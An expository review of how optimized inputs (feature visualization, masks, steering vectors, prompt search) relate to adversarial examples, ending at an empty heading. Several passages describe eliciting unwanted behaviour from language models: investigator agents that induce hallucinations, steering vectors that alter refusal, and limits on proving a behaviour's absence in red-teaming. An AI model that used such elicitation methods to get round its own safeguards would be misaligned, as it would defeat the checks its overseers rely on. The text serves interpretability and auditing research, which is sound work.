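# Optimized explanations and adversarial attacks: when an extreme input shows how a model works

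## Four methods that push a model to an extreme

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work them out by experiment. In one common kind of experiment, a computer searches for the input, or the change inside the network, that makes some response as large as possible, and a person then studies what it finds.

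Feature visualization builds an image that activates one chosen part of a network as strongly as possible. An extremal mask keeps only the small part of an image that best preserves the network's response. A learned steering vector is a list of numbers that changes what a language model writes when a researcher adds it to the model's internal state. Prompt search looks for text that brings out a chosen behaviour. A result from any of these four methods is *optimized evidence* when someone uses it as evidence about the model. *Natural inputs* are the kind the model receives in training or ordinary use.

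The same sort of search produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which started with photographs that an image classifier labelled correctly and changed their pixels by amounts hardly visible to a person. One set was made for a classifier called AlexNet, which labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". Earlier, the paper collected the natural images to which a given part of the network responded most, to work out what that part detects. Both exercises are maximizations with nearly the same mathematics, though collecting the images is meant to explain the network and altering them is meant to break it. A striking result may therefore show either a mechanism that the model normally uses or a weakness that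 only the search reached.

### Units, activations, gradients and the residual stream

A network computes in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers into a new list. A *unit*, or neuron, is one position in such a list together with the calculation that fills it, often a weighted sum with negative results set to zero.

An *activation* is the number that a unit computes for a particular input. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for layer l, where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input x. A layer's activations form a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a direction in that space is a particular combination of units.

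The *gradient* of a response lists, for each number in the input, how fast the response would rise if that number increased slightly. Training follows gradients with respect to the weights. The methods here freeze the weights and follow the gradient with respect to the input or an internal state.

The *residual stream* is part of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads this sum and adds its output to it. If a researcher adds a vector at one layer, it therefore reaches later layers unless one of them cancels it, which makes the stream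 a convenient place to steer the model.

### The shared form

All of these searches fit one template:

z* = argmax over z in Z of [ R(z) − λ·P(z) ]

Here z is whatever the search may vary, and Z is the set of allowed choices. R(z) is the model's response, P(z) is a penalty for properties the researcher does not want, and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty's weight. "Argmax" means the z that gives the highest value. The researcher can impose a constraint as a hard limit on Z or as a penalty in P.

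Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave an early and simple example in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They looked for the image I that maximizes S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is a classifier's score for one class and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. They started from a blank image and used the gradient to change it. They maximized the raw score rather than the probability the classifier computes from it, because a search can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of all the other classes.

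*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the gradient ascent step as x ← x + η·∂f/∂x, where x is the input, f is the activation and η is the step size. Each step computes the gradient of f and moves the input a little way along it. Repeating this finds a local maximum, which may not be the largest possible, so "the largest effect" nearly always means the largest that a particular search found.

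| Method | What the search varies | What it maximizes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | All the pixels of an image | The activation of a chosen unit, or a class score | Penalties on size or fine-grained noise |
| Extremal mask | Which parts of one given image stay visible | The model's response to what remains | A fixed area and a smooth outline |
| Learned steering vector | A vector added to the activations | The probability of a target output, or the change in later activations | The layer where it enters, and often its length |
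| Prompt search | The tokens of a prompt | An activation, or a score for the behaviour sought | Prompt length and readable text |
| Adversarial example | A small change to one natural input | The model's error, or its score for a wrong label | The size of the change |

The last column matters more than it seems to. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, arranges image methods on a spectrum by how strongly they constrain the search. With no constraint, the search returns noisy patterns that the article links closely to adversarial examples. At the other end, the search can only pick existing photographs from a dataset. Noisy patterns are still a problem with newer tools. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar artifacts from plain maximization along a direction in activation space.

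Mask methods remove much of this freedom because they start from a real image and choose only which pixels to keep and which to blur. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area to be kept and search for the smooth mask of that area that produces the highest response. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) extends mask optimization to text.

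A learned steering vector changes the model's computation and leaves the input alone. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze a small version of GPT-2 and used gradients to find a vector that made it produce a chosen sentence. When the vector was added in the middle layers, the outputs scored above 99 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. At the embedding layer, where the text first comes in, the score was 34. If a suitable vector can make GPT-2 write practically any sentence from a film script or a news report, then finding one for a given sentence is very little evidence that GPT-2 was inclined to write it.

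Researchers train some steering vectors and compute others directly from activations. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, contrast trained vectors with simpler ones, computed by subtracting average activations on examples without a behaviour from average activations on examples with it. In the 2024 forum post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, the author trains a vector without choosing a target behaviour. The training adjusts the vector, which is applied in an early layer, to change later activations as much as possible, and the author then looks at what the model does. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also trains directions, but uses them to swap part of one run's internal state into another run.

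Text is harder to search than pixels because words can't be changed in tiny steps, but the objective is similar. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, search for pairs of prompt and output that score highly. One of their scores rewards a French prompt that gets an English continuation. For feature visualization in language models, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe an objective equal to the activation minus λ times the average surprise per token. The lower the probability the model assigns to a token, the higher the surprise. Lowering λ strengthens the activations but turns the prompts from readable text into gibberish. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a language model to do the searching by writing prompts that bring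 out a chosen behaviour in another model.

Szegedy and colleagues reversed the template to find adversarial examples. They fixed the wrong label they wanted and minimized the change that produced it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead maximized the model's error while changing no pixel by more than a tiny amount ε. Small changes are enough because they add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by ε·m·n. For a photograph, n can be in the hundreds of thousands.

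### A toy unit with a dormant term

Take a unit with two inputs that computes

f = max(0, x₁) + 10·max(0, x₂ − 3).

Suppose that on natural inputs x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Then x₂ never gets near 3, the second term stays at zero, and f = x₁. Someone who observed this unit only on natural inputs would conclude that it outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, which is correct for all the inputs they saw.

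If a search can vary both inputs from 0 to 5, it returns x₁ = 5, x₂ = 5, where f = 25, with 5 coming from x₁ and 20 from the second term. Someone who saw only this input and its score would probably call f a detector for x₂. The second term is a *dormant pathway*, a computation that is inactive on natural inputs but can be activated by an optimized input or an intervention.

If x₂ is held at or below 1, the search returns f = 5, all of it from x₁. This input is still unnatural, because x₁ is five times the largest value the unit normally receives, but it produces the response through the unit's normal mechanism. So an input being unnatural is not enough reason to reject a result.

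A penalty can do the same job as a hard limit, though less predictably. Suppose we subtract λ(x₁² + x₂²) from the response, the kind of size penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used. Raising x₂ to 5 adds 20 to the response and 25λ to the penalty, so it improves the total only if λ is below 0.8. The search finds a response of about 20.6 when λ is just under that value and about 0.6 when it is just over. A researcher who tried one setting of λ and published the picture would therefore give one of two quite different accounts of the same unit.

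The result of gradient ascent also depends on the starting point. At a typical natural input, the gradient of f is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so gradient ascent raises x₁ to 5, leaves x₂ unchanged, and stops at f = 5. If starting points are drawn evenly from the whole square, two in five have x₂ above 3, and gradient ascent from those points reaches f = 25.

Steering routinely moves a real network's activations into regions that natural inputs never reach. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under practical assumptions that a steered residual stream almost surely (with probability one) matches no state that any prompt produces. This is mainly because a model with a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, which produce a finite set of points in a continuous space, and almost any point in that space lies outside the set. The theorem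 rules out only an exact match, so a prompt could still lead to a very similar state or to the same behaviour. However, when they tried to recover a matching prompt on three open-weight models, the closest candidates remained far from the steered states.

Optimized prompts can also raise a score in an unintended way. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) had a search rewrite one sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan, so that a model would expect economists to find the plan "rash" rather than "sound". A person would describe the politician as careless. The search produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which raised the score by evoking the medical sense of "rash". This shows that the two senses of the word share a token and that mentioning illness makes the model more likely to predict it, but shows nothing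 about how the model judges policy.

### Four claims that such a result might support

The weakest claim is **existence**, that some input has this effect. The toy unit gives 25 at (5, 5), which anyone can check by running it. Checking for a behaviour in text also requires a judge, a model or rubric that decides whether a response shows that behaviour. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that changing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the responses stay the same. An existence claim covers only the kind of thing the search varied. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating the ease of steering a model as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect.

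**Mechanism** is the claim that the model normally computes this way. The result of 25 fails this test badly, since four fifths of it comes from a term that is normally inactive. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, the experiment shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism. Other activations may have the same effect. The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* started with one learned vector that made a model write code and found more than 800 others with much the same effect, all at right angles to one another, which can hardly each be the place where the model decides to write code.

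**Propensity** is how often a model behaves in a certain way over a stated range of situations. A maximum can't measure it, because a maximum is a single point and a frequency needs a sample. The toy unit, for example, never goes above 1 on natural inputs. Li and colleagues report that their trained investigators reached an 85% hallucination rate in the model they targeted. That number measures how good the investigators are at eliciting hallucinations, and an ordinary user would encounter them at a different rate. General ability isn't a substitute for measuring propensity either. In tests of 2025 models, *PropensityBench* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high on general ability, but Gemini had one of the highest propensities for unsafe choices, while Claude had one of the lower ones among the strong models.

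Auditors would most like to claim **absence**, meaning that the model never does a particular thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a system's capabilities but not upper bounds. The usual reason is weak *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show a capability or behaviour that ordinary prompting does not reveal. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) raises the same problem for red teams, groups hired to make a model misbehave, when they find nothing. A failed search still gives some evidence of absence, and a better search gives more, but repetition can mislead. In the toy example, a thousand runs of gradient ascent from natural starting points will all return a maximum of 5, although the unit reaches 25.

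## The case that optimized outputs show what a model has learned

When a search drives a unit or class score in a frozen network to an extreme, it does so through weights learned in training, so in a weak sense every optimized result shows something the network learned. But a network can contain a computation that natural inputs never trigger, like the toy unit's dormant term. A stronger case requires evidence that searches tend to find patterns the network also uses on natural inputs. Most of that evidence comes from work on image classifiers between 2017 and 2022, and two experiments from 2026 repeated the central result.

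### Causes and correlates

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert made the basic argument for optimization in *Feature Visualization*. The photographs that activate a unit most may not show what it detects. For example, dog fur nearly always appears in photographs with eyes and a nose, so the top photographs may not distinguish a fur detector from an eye detector. An optimized image can distinguish them, at least in principle, because the search changes a pixel only if the change raises the activation.

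For example, the toy unit can be given a third input, x₃, which f ignores but which equals x₁ on every natural input. On those inputs, f follows x₃ as closely as x₁, so observing more of them won't show which one f uses. The gradient does show this, because it is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₃. Gradient ascent therefore raises only x₁.

The article's best example is a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Plain optimization produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward-curving edges. Olah and his co-authors then rewarded the search for producing several images that differed from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so they guessed that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. They checked this against photographs and found that one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.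 This is a good test because a dog-head detector would not have responded to the spoon. But the first optimized image alone would have misled them, and they warn that rewarding variety can itself make stray eyes appear.

All of these images needed constraints, because without them the search returned noise, which the article describes as "finding ways to activate neurons that don't occur in real life". If that is correct, we can learn little from unconstrained results about how a model normally works. Two years later, a group at MIT argued that many such patterns do occur in real life but that people can't see them.

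### Training a classifier on mislabelled attacks

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker can choose from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes too small to notice:

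E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A *non-robust* feature is one that meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, a classifier might sort grey images of 50 by 50 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, into two classes. In one class each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey, and in the other 0.01 darker. Each pixel also varies independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.25, so nobody could tell the classes apart by eye. But the average of all 2,500 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.25/√2500 = 0.005, so a classifier that checks whether this average is above mid-grey will be right about 98% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 towards the other class, about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, cuts its accuracy to about 2%. The attack works because the classifier relies on a real pattern that is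 invisible to people and easy to reverse, not because the classifier is faulty.

To test whether real classifiers do the same, Ilyas and colleagues trained one in the normal way. They picked a new class for each training image, altered the image imperceptibly until the classifier chose that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of cats marked "deer". They then trained a new classifier on this dataset alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

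They chose the new classes either at random or by a fixed rule that always replaces a given class with the same other class. The table gives the accuracy on the unaltered test images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs.

| What the classifier trained on | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
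| Attacked images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores but is the strongest evidence. Suppose the rule changes the label "cat" to "deer". In the new training set, every image that a person would recognise as a cat is then labelled "deer", so a classifier that learned only from visible cues would call every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. A score of 43.7% means that the invisible pattern often outweighed the visible one. Since nobody altered the test images, the pattern must also be present in ordinary photographs. The attacks on the first classifier must therefore have worked, at least in part, by inserting patterns that do predict the class.

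This also suggests why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule dataset and found that the original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from it.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the noise in an unconstrained image may accurately show something the network uses, and a smoothness penalty may remove it just because people can't read it. They themselves argue that imposing human preferences on an explanation hides features that ordinary models use to predict.

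### The replies

The journal Distill invited other researchers to comment and published six replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the relabelling results, and that no attempt at replication failed.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the attacks had leaked faint traces of ordinary, robust features into the images. Goh trained a simple classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only ten provably robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set, well above chance, so leakage explains a good part of the random-label result. With fixed-rule labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, as one would expect if the robust features point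 to the wrong class. The fixed-rule experiment therefore deserves more weight.

Goh also found a problem with the definition. One construction in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) combines many weak, fragile patterns into a single useful one, much like the grey images above. The other mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and the mixture counts as useful and non-robust even though all of its usefulness comes from the robust part. The relabelling experiment does rule out such mixtures as the explanation, because an attack would flip only the useless part, and the new classifier would then learn the wrong class from the useful part.

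Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that seem to contain no useful pattern. Each was optimized to fool one classifier without changing the predictions of ten others trained on the same data. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary attacks fooled a newly trained classifier 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these attacks, the new classifier scored 2.5% on the true labels because it had learned almost entirely from the visible features.

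Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples from data with no fragile patterns to exploit. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple light-or-dark rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment of the debate, concludes that the features behind adversarial sensitivity help to label natural data and are not just overfitting. That conclusion is fair for standard attacks, but not for Nakkiran's example, where the sensitivity came from overfitting to wrong labels.

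A third objection was that the wrong labels carry information about the first classifier, so the second partly copies it. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this copying works without any attack. Wallace briefly trained a classifier, kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, labelled them with its wrong predictions, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set.

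In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT group accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs and said they had never meant to deny it. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because other attacks exploit features that help with normal classification. They replied to Wallace that their explanation predicts that features can be copied from one network to another. They added that Nakkiran's dataset also pairs images with a trained classifier's wrong answers, but a new classifier trained on it learns nothing useful.

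That reply mostly succeeds, and Wallace's reading does little to weaken the case for optimized evidence anyway. If a second classifier can recover the first one's features from its attacks, the attacks contain information about what the first one learned, though how much is less clear. The MIT group also said that classifiers trained on the fixed-rule images follow the invisible pattern more than the visible one. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary attacks, this held when the limit applied to the total size of the change (33.2% against 27.3%), but not when it applied to each pixel separately (23.7% against 40.4%).

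### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

If non-robust features cause the noise, a network that can't rely on them should produce recognisable pictures under the same unconstrained search. Adversarial training aims to create such a network. At every step, it finds the small change to each training image that increases the error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image:

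min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the weights and L for the error.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained one network to resist adversarial attacks and another in the ordinary way. They then searched for images that maximized the activation of single units in the last layer before the output, with no smoothness penalty. The ordinary network's images mostly looked meaningless and often resembled the image the search started from. The robust network's images showed recognisable features, and a given unit produced the same concept from different starting photographs and from random noise. The concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, which is good evidence that it wasn't an artifact of the search.

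Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust classifier to generate pictures. They started from random images with roughly the right statistics for a class and used gradients to raise the class score. The results looked like plausible photographs, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. They scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, which rates images by another classifier's confidence, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. They did much worse than BigGAN on a measure that compares generated pictures with real ones, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain the gap by saying that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which also tend to work on the classifier that does the scoring. So even when people recognise a picture, part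 of its effect on a classifier may come from patterns they can't see.

These results make the noise from ordinary networks look less like a failure of the method, because the same search produces clear pictures when the network has learned different features. But they don't provide a way to interpret an ordinary network. Adversarial training produces a different network, usually a less accurate one, and a clear picture of what it detects may not match what the original detects. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is a problem for auditors, who usually receive a finished model and have no control over its training.

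### A bee, a fly and a traffic light

Another way to get readable results is to limit the search to images that a generator can produce. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) searched over the internal activations of BigGAN for a small patch that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer when pasted into photographs. When they looked for a patch that would make the classifier label bees as flies, an ordinary pixel-by-pixel search produced textured noise. The generator's patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that the classifier treats a bee with colourful balls as a fly.

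The circles might have been irrelevant, though. A generator tends to draw natural-looking things whether or not they matter, and a hidden pattern in the patch could have caused the effect. Casper and colleagues had reason to consider this because their patches were far more effective than natural images. Real photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch, gave an average confidence in that class of 0.24%. Their ten best patches still gave an average confidence of 31% when printed and photographed next to everyday objects.

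So they tested the idea with an ordinary object that has coloured circles, a traffic light. When they pasted a picture of one into a photograph of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". Nobody had optimized the picture, so a hidden pattern in it can't explain the change. This is the same kind of check as the spoon, but stronger, because the researchers used their hypothesis to cause a new mistake.

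The test does not show how often a traffic light has this effect, because Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for most of their hypotheses and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the patch worked best. They call the evaluation a proof of concept. The method also depends on a person noticing the right motif in the patches.

### Later tests

Later researchers studied which attacks contain useful patterns and which networks can use them. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeated the relabelling experiment with single changes that each fool a classifier on many images, and found some useful signal but less than in ordinary attacks. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) extended the work on robust classifiers to a modern image generator. It used a classifier's gradients to guide the generator,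 and got better pictures with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one.

The most direct challenge came from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which found that non-robust features are useful only to networks with the same kind of training objective. A pattern that helps networks trained on labelled images does little for networks trained to fill in missing parts of images. This weakens the idea that the patterns are in the data for any learner to find, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what one particular network learned. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) questions a different part of the theory, reporting that attacks contain features people can recognise and that these contribute to the wrong answers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial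 examples to interference between features, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has units.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Classifiers trained only on the relabelled attacks scored 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Since they chose the new labels at random, the leakage that Goh measured could account for some of this. They also tested how well the patterns hold up when image quality changes. Blur, noise and similar corruptions lowered an ordinary classifier's score on tissue images from 88.55% to 24.89%, and an adversarially trained one's from 76.08% to 45.78%. So an attack can expose a pattern that a classifier uses but that works only on images much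 like its training set.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how many attacks exploit patterns in the data and how many exploit quirks of one network. They reasoned that a pattern in the data should also affect other networks trained on the same data, so they trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starting weights. They counted an attack as a bug if it barely changed the copies' answers. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels, their loosest definition classed 39.6% of successful attacks as bugs. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8 levels. Within this range of very small changes, giving the attacker more room made successful attacks less likely to be classed as bugs, whereas in the toy unit, more room led the search away from the normal mechanism.

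Crawford and colleagues also found an easier way to tell the two kinds apart. When they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the classifier's training, ordinary attacks still produced the wrong answer 95.1% of the time, but attacks designed not to affect the copies did so only 3.9% of the time. Almost anyone can run this test, since it doesn't require retraining a large model four times, which few auditors have the resources to do. Neither check settles what an auditor should do with a result that fails it, because a quirk of one network's weights is still part of how that network works, and that network may be the one in use.

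## The case that optimized outputs exploit weaknesses

The relabelling experiments show that many attacks contain patterns a network learned from its data. But a search can also push a response to an extreme when the input contains no such pattern, because thousands of tiny effects can add up to a large one. Even if the search finds something the network normally responds to, the maximum gives very little information about how the network responds to other inputs.

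### Ten thousand small changes

An ordinary image file stores each pixel's brightness in 256 steps and loses any finer detail. Goodfellow and colleagues start from the idea that a sensible classifier should therefore ignore changes of about one step, then explain why a linear classifier can't.

Their answer is the shift of ε·m·n given earlier, which comes from a unit's weighted sum of n pixel values, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. To raise the sum as far as possible, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Pixel i then adds ε·|wᵢ| to the sum, so the total shift is

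ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n,

where m is the mean absolute weight, the average size of the weights once we ignore their signs.

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000. If ε is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about two and a half of the 256 steps), each pixel adds 0.01m on average, but the total is 0.01 × m × 10,000 = 100m. The attacker would get the same shift by switching 100 average pixels between black and white, which anyone would notice.

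Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel. With weights of similar size, the sum typically moves by about ε·m·√n = m, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar contrast in training, where their network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits after ordinary training. Training on images with random noise added left the rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, while training on attacked images cut it to 17.9%.

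The calculation doesn't require the altered image to contain an eye, a wheel or any other recognizable feature. The change is a map of the signs of the weights, and no single pixel in it matters much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Adding the sign map at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, and they couldn't see how the map related to 3s or 7s.

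The calculation also works regardless of how the weights got their values. In the earlier example of the grey images, the faint pattern really did separate the two classes, and Ilyas and colleagues explain many attacks by patterns of this kind. But the effects of weights that training left at arbitrary values add up just as well.

A search for a high class score can exploit the same sum. Goodfellow and colleagues moved images of random noise one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. Averaged over the ten classes, the step succeeded 75.3% of the time, and the results still looked like noise. They suggest that when other researchers' fooling images had rich geometric structure, it came from biases built into the search, since an image doesn't need such structure to fool a network. If so, a person could read meaning into the part of an optimized image that contributes least to fooling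 the network.

### Bigger images and bigger responses

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the unit's ordinary response also grows with n. If we double the number of pixels and keep the same spread of weights and brightness, the ordinary response doubles along with the attacker's shift, so the attack is no stronger relative to it. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the images took about the same change per pixel at both sizes.

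They also built a case where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier gives weights near 0 to the left half and near 1 to the right, so the two classes score about 0 and about 5,000. The average weight magnitude m is 0.5, so an attacker with ε = 0.01 shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50. Reaching the midpoint between the classes takes a shift of 2,500. The attacker would have to turn the whole right half grey, and then a person couldn't tell the class either.

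We learn little from ε·m·n unless we compare it with the gap between the classes. Tanay and Griffin also dispute the claim that the 3-and-7 pattern is unrecognizable. They point out that the classifier's weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show when an attack's effect does grow faster than the ordinary response as inputs are added. Programmers usually start a network with random weights of typical size 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. On an ordinary image, the weighted inputs partly cancel, so the unit's activation stays about the same size however many inputs it has. An attacker who changes each input by ε can make all the changes push the same way, so they add up to about ε·(1/√n)·n = ε·√n. With ε = 0.01, that is 1 for ten thousand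 pixels and 10 for a million. In Tanay and Griffin's examples, the weights line up with the data, so the ordinary response doesn't cancel and the ratio of the attack's effect to the ordinary response stays constant.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this √n growth for most standard networks before any training. In their experiments it persisted after training, though strong gradient penalties weakened and eventually removed it. The result for untrained networks is the best support for the sceptical view, because it shows that a network that has learned nothing can still respond strongly to an optimized input.

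Recent measurements show the effect the √n rule predicts, but a smaller one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three sets of pictures, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 pixels to 400 by 400. They measured the mean squared change per pixel that fooled a network on 90% of the images it normally got right. Among the most robust networks, this change fell from the lowest resolution to the highest by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the rule would predict a factor of 39 if nothing else changed. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

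They also compared attacks that aim for one particular wrong label with attacks that accept any wrong label. Aiming for a particular label required larger changes to the image, but the difference shrank as image size increased, and targeted attacks were practical for every pair of starting and target classes. If a search can get nearly any label from nearly any image, its success with one label is weak evidence about what the network associates with that label.

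### Overlapping features

Small effects can also add up inside a network, through interference between features that share its units. The network stores such features as overlapping directions in activation space. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature j as

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ·(vⱼ·vᵢ).

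Here aᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, vᵢ is its direction, and vⱼ·vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. On natural inputs most features are inactive, so the sum stays small. But suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. An attacker who activates each of them by only 0.1 raises the reading by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5, even though feature j is absent.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small networks where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. The attacks found by ordinary gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. The researchers also found signs of the same structure in image classifiers, mainly ones they had deliberately built with a narrow layer.

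*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* uses interference to explain why attacks look like noise. On this account, an attack pushes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. The paper also reinterprets the relabelling experiment, suggesting that a new classifier could learn from attacked images because they contain fragments of many useful features, even if none is the feature the attack targeted. If so, an optimized image could contain many features the network has learned and still mislead us about what one unit normally detects.

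*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still lists unnatural-looking images that excite a unit as a difficulty for feature visualization, and warns that hand-designed penalties against them may introduce their own biases.

### Two functions with the same extremes

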